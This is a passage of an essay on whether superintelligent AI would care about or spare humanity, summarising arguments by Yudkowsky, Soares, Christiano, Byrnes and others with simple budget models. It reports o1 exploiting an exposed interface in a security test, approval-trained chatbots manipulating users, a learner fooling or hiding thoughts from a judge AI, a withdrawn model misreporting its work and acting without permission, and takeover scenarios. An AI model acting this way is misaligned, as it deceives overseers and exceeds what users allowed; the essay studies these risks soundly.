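In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses a security exercise given to OpenAI's model o1 to show how persistently a trained system can pursue a goal. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that reached correct answers. Yudkowsky argues that this training teaches a model to notice errors, back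 up and try another route, and that the model will do the same on problems its makers didn't foresee. The shortcut harmed nobody, so the case is better evidence that o1 was persistent than that it was ruthless.

The premises show only that something other than ability has to supply the protection, not that anyone has to supply it deliberately. Humans evolved concern for others without anyone intending it. A model might pick up restraint from the people it imitates, or learn ethics roughly as Railton thinks infants do. The protection has to be deliberate only if developers can't rely on it arising by accident.

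### Ways of specifying safety

Critics sometimes object that nobody can write down the whole of human morality. That is true, but developers have several ways to specify safe behaviour, and most of them don't require a complete description:

- They can write rules, such as a ban on spending a customer's money without permission.
- They can change the rewards, as Hughes and colleagues did when they penalised agents for being ahead of others.
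- They can choose training data that contains examples of decent conduct.
- They can teach a character, by describing the kind of agent the model should be and training it to act like one.

All four methods can go wrong. A rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A reward depends on what somebody measures, so a model may learn to please the person who rates it. Examples can teach more than the developer intended, as emergent misalignment shows. A model can also learn to describe a good character without having one.

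### An agent with a budget

Even when developers give an agent some concern for people, the effect depends on the form of that concern. Suppose the agent has B units of a resource and spends x on its own goal and y on people's welfare, so x + y = B.

If the agent cares only about x, then y = 0 however large B is. An agent with real concern may also give nothing. Suppose it maximises x + λy, where λ is the weight of its concern. Giving away a unit lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, so even at λ = 0.9 the agent keeps everything. A smaller λ was enough in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating gave the other player more than the cooperator lost.

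The first units of help usually matter more than later ones, as a first meal matters more than a tenth. A logarithm has this property, so suppose the agent maximises

x + w ln y,

where w is the strength of its concern. One more unit for people adds about w/y and costs 1. The agent stops giving when these are equal, at y = w, provided it has that much to give. The budget has dropped out, so if B grows a thousandfold, people get no more than before.

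The agent's own goal may also have diminishing returns. In that case it maximises

ln x + w ln y,

and stops giving when 1/x = w/y, which means y = wx. Since x + y = B, people get y = wB/(1 + w), which is a fixed share of the budget.

The table shows how much people receive from three agents. The second has w = 5, and the third has w = 0.01.

| Budget B | Maximises x | Maximises x + 5 ln y | Maximises ln x + 0.01 ln y |
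|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 5 | 9,901 |

With a budget of 10, the second agent gives away half of what it has and the third looks almost completely selfish, but with a budget of a million, the third gives nearly 2,000 times as much as the second. A developer who tested both while they were weak would wrongly choose the second, which gives far less at the larger budget.

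### Whether slight concern would be enough

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think a superintelligence that doesn't care about people would kill them. They add in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks AI is fairly likely to care a little, and that this could be enough to keep people alive.

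Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, begins with an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Living things contain energy it could use, and it can take that energy as well as the Sun's. People might also build a second superintelligence that competes with the first, and killing people may be easier than watching them forever. Trade wouldn't protect them for long, because a capable enough AI could use their atoms to build a better trading partner. Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the horses that outlasted their economic use are still around because some people like horses.

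Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth alone just because it easily could, as a common reply about the vastness of space assumes. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

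Yudkowsky also considers whether people could trade their work for the sunlight. Economists have shown that a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. By specialising and trading, Freedonia cuts its labour from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania cuts its labour from 50 to 45, and each still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. But this assumes that both countries' workers go on existing. If the stronger side can take the weaker side's land, it may gain more from the land than from the trade. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

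Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, accepts that an AI would lose something by sparing people but thinks the loss is so small that almost any preference for sparing them would outweigh it. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on many things, including preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well. Christiano therefore thinks the dispute should be about whether an AI would care a tiny amount, and he considers Soares overconfident that it wouldn't.

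He has some reasons to expect AI systems to care slightly about others. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and they devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Developers train AI systems on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for at least seeming kind. Since a tiny amount of kindness takes almost none of an agent's resources, neither competition nor training would do much to remove it.

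Christiano's comparison with human spending assumes that an AI's concern for people would work more like a share of its budget than a fixed sum. The budget example shows why his hope depends on this. Suppose an agent maximises ln x + w ln y, with w at one trillionth and the Sun's whole output as its budget. People would get about 380 trillion watts. That is almost 500 times the 800 billion watts that Yudkowsky says would keep eight billion human bodies running, though only about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives now. People could live on that if the agent used it carefully. But if the agent maximises x + w ln y, a larger budget doesn't give people more, and they survive only if w happens to cover what they need.

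Soares's main objection is about y. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but expects it to build an improved version of whatever it cared about. Similarly, people who preserved nature but also wanted to end the suffering of wild animals might change it so much that little of the original remained. We defined y as people's welfare in the example, but a trained agent might instead value another quantity that rises and falls with people's welfare in ordinary conditions. With a large enough budget, it could increase that quantity without any people.

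In a later exchange, Christiano replied that an agent that cared about weaker creatures would presumably ask them about a planned improvement and try something else if they said they would hate it. Soares thought creatures with inconsistent wishes could agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. But he came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around in an altered form instead of killing them.

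Christiano's argument about confidence is the stronger one, because it is hard to be nearly certain that a mind trained on human writing will have no trace of concern for humans, and a trace might be enough for it to spare them. But he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, mostly because AIs might fight each other, kill people while seizing power, or want something incompatible with human life. He expects any concern for humans to come from training and from the messy way that minds acquire preferences, and doesn't claim that intelligence produces it.

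### Knowing what people meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected that the machine in these arguments is too stupid to be dangerous. In one example, developers tell a machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a truly intelligent system would notice that it had misunderstood its developers. A machine this confused about what people meant would, he argued, be confused about everything else too, and so "would never have become powerful in the first place".

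In 2013 the writer Rob Bensinger replied that an AI might notice its makers' mistake and not care. The agent that maximises x + 5 ln y with a budget of 1,000 gives people 5 units, an outcome worth about 1,003 by its own formula. If it then works out that its makers meant to write ln x + 5 ln y, which would have given people 833 units, it has no reason to correct the mistake, because that outcome is worth only about 200 by the formula it has. Häggström's selfish planner likewise had no reason to become kind.

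The makers could give the agent the goal of doing what they intended, and its understanding would then help them. But Bensinger points out that they have to add this goal early, while the system is still too simple to help them check whether they have specified it correctly. By the time it could help, it would already be judging any correction by the goal they had given it.

He also thinks intelligence is easier to train than kindness. Intelligence helps with nearly every goal, so developers have many reasons to want it. They can also check against reality whether a system is getting better at solving problems, but they have no comparable test for whether its answers to moral dilemmas are improving.

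Language models have weakened part of this reply. Bensinger was mostly thinking of goals that programmers write in code for a machine that doesn't yet understand English. Developers now start with a model that has already learned a great deal about what people mean, and train it to act on what it has learned. One of Loosemore's defenders had suggested something similar, a machine with the goals of being friendly and understanding English, which would learn what "friendly" involves as its English improved. Starting with a model that understands language greatly reduces the problem of timing. Loosemore deserves some credit here, since today's models rarely misread a request as badly as the machine with the dopamine drip.

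But that proposal assumes the machine already wants to be friendly, and someone has to make it want that. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained for approval could identify gullible users and used that ability to harm them. The distinction between knowing and caring therefore applies better to newer systems than the worry about misunderstanding does.

### Planning and imitation

Why, then, are today's models mostly well behaved? Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, attributes it to imitation and doesn't expect it to last. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

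Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that an AI able to run a company for years can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two possible explanations for how it finds actions that work.

One kind of AI has a goal and searches for actions that will achieve it, as reinforcement-learning agents and planning programs do. Byrnes argues that such systems are ruthless by default, because they consider any action that would work. If the goal is to make a person happy, the plan may involve drugging them. If the AI loses reward for lying only when somebody notices, it learns to avoid getting caught.

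The other is imitation. An AI that predicts what a skilled person would do, and then does it, also copies that person's restraint. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text, so he isn't surprised that they are mostly decent.

He expects this to change because he thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will find a way to make them plan towards outcomes with full force. Either way, he predicts ruthlessness unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

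To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on the ideas' results, since otherwise errors would pile up. As what the models had learned from humans became a smaller share of their knowledge over the centuries, their restraint would fade.

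Some of the experiments fit this account. The agents in Gathering had nobody to imitate, and they attacked each other whenever doing so increased their reward. The chatbots rewarded for approval soon lost much of their initial restraint. OpenAI's reasoning models gave less to the common fund than conventional models, though that difference could have other causes.

One reader of the essay asked why there should be only two ways to do impressive things. Byrnes answered that if a third approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about current research, but it doesn't rule out mixtures of the two. Another reader noted that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how companies train language models, so claims that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation may soon be out of date. Language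 models have also done a good deal of original research since February, which makes it less likely that they will stall as imitators.

If so, much depends on whether a model that starts by imitating people keeps their values when it learns to plan. Some readers expect it to, because humans also plan towards outcomes and most aren't ruthless. One of them thought it more likely than not that developers could teach a model good character early, keep reinforcing it, and end up with a capable and decent agent.

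Byrnes doubts that the reinforcement would keep working. Training a model to say that it will be honest makes it honest because, in human writing, people who say this usually go on to tell the truth. If everyone in the training text who promised honesty then lied, the same training would make the model dishonest. So the further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect the method to work. Developers could use a second, unchanging AI to judge the first, but Byrnes expects a strong learner to find ways to fool the judge.

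Another reader argued that pretending to care takes effort, and that someone who secretly exploited their friends would lose them. In the reader's account, evolution favoured people who seemed like good allies, and the result was mostly real kindness. The reader thought developers could select AIs in the same way, with the advantage that they can watch everything a system does and partly see what it is thinking. Byrnes replied that lying is emotionally tiring but not hard to keep track of, since anyone can switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. He added that if developers trained an AI against deceptive thoughts whenever they detected them, it might learn to hide its thoughts. He also said that evolution selected the brain's system of rewards over many generations, while AI developers usually write the rewards themselves.

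Byrnes makes a good case that planning doesn't create concern for others, but it is less clear that planning destroys existing concern. A parent who spends ten years planning a child's education doesn't love the child less afterward. The danger to existing concern comes mainly from continued learning with rewards that leave out people's welfare or measure it badly. Neither Byrnes nor his critics can say how much such learning it would take to undo what a model learned from people.

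Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. Human brains also learn by planning and reward, and evolution gave them social instincts that make most people care about others, so he thinks a machine equivalent of those instincts probably exists. But he allows that this equivalent might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which developers couldn't practically reproduce.

### A cancelled release

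In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at most weeks before it was due to appear in ChatGPT. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

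One would expect this if capability and good conduct have to come from different parts of training. A more capable model behaved worse, even though OpenAI wanted it to behave well and was testing for that. The case doesn't show that greater capability caused the worse behaviour, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. OpenAI also didn't say that the model had seriously harmed anyone. But going beyond what the user has authorised in order to finish a task is a mild version of the behaviour one would expect if the third premise is true.

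Even a model that passes such tests may be harmless mainly because its capabilities are still limited. Suppose a developer judges that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mostly because they aren't yet capable of causing one. Each improvement in capability would remove some of that protection, and the developer would need safeguards and training good enough to replace it.
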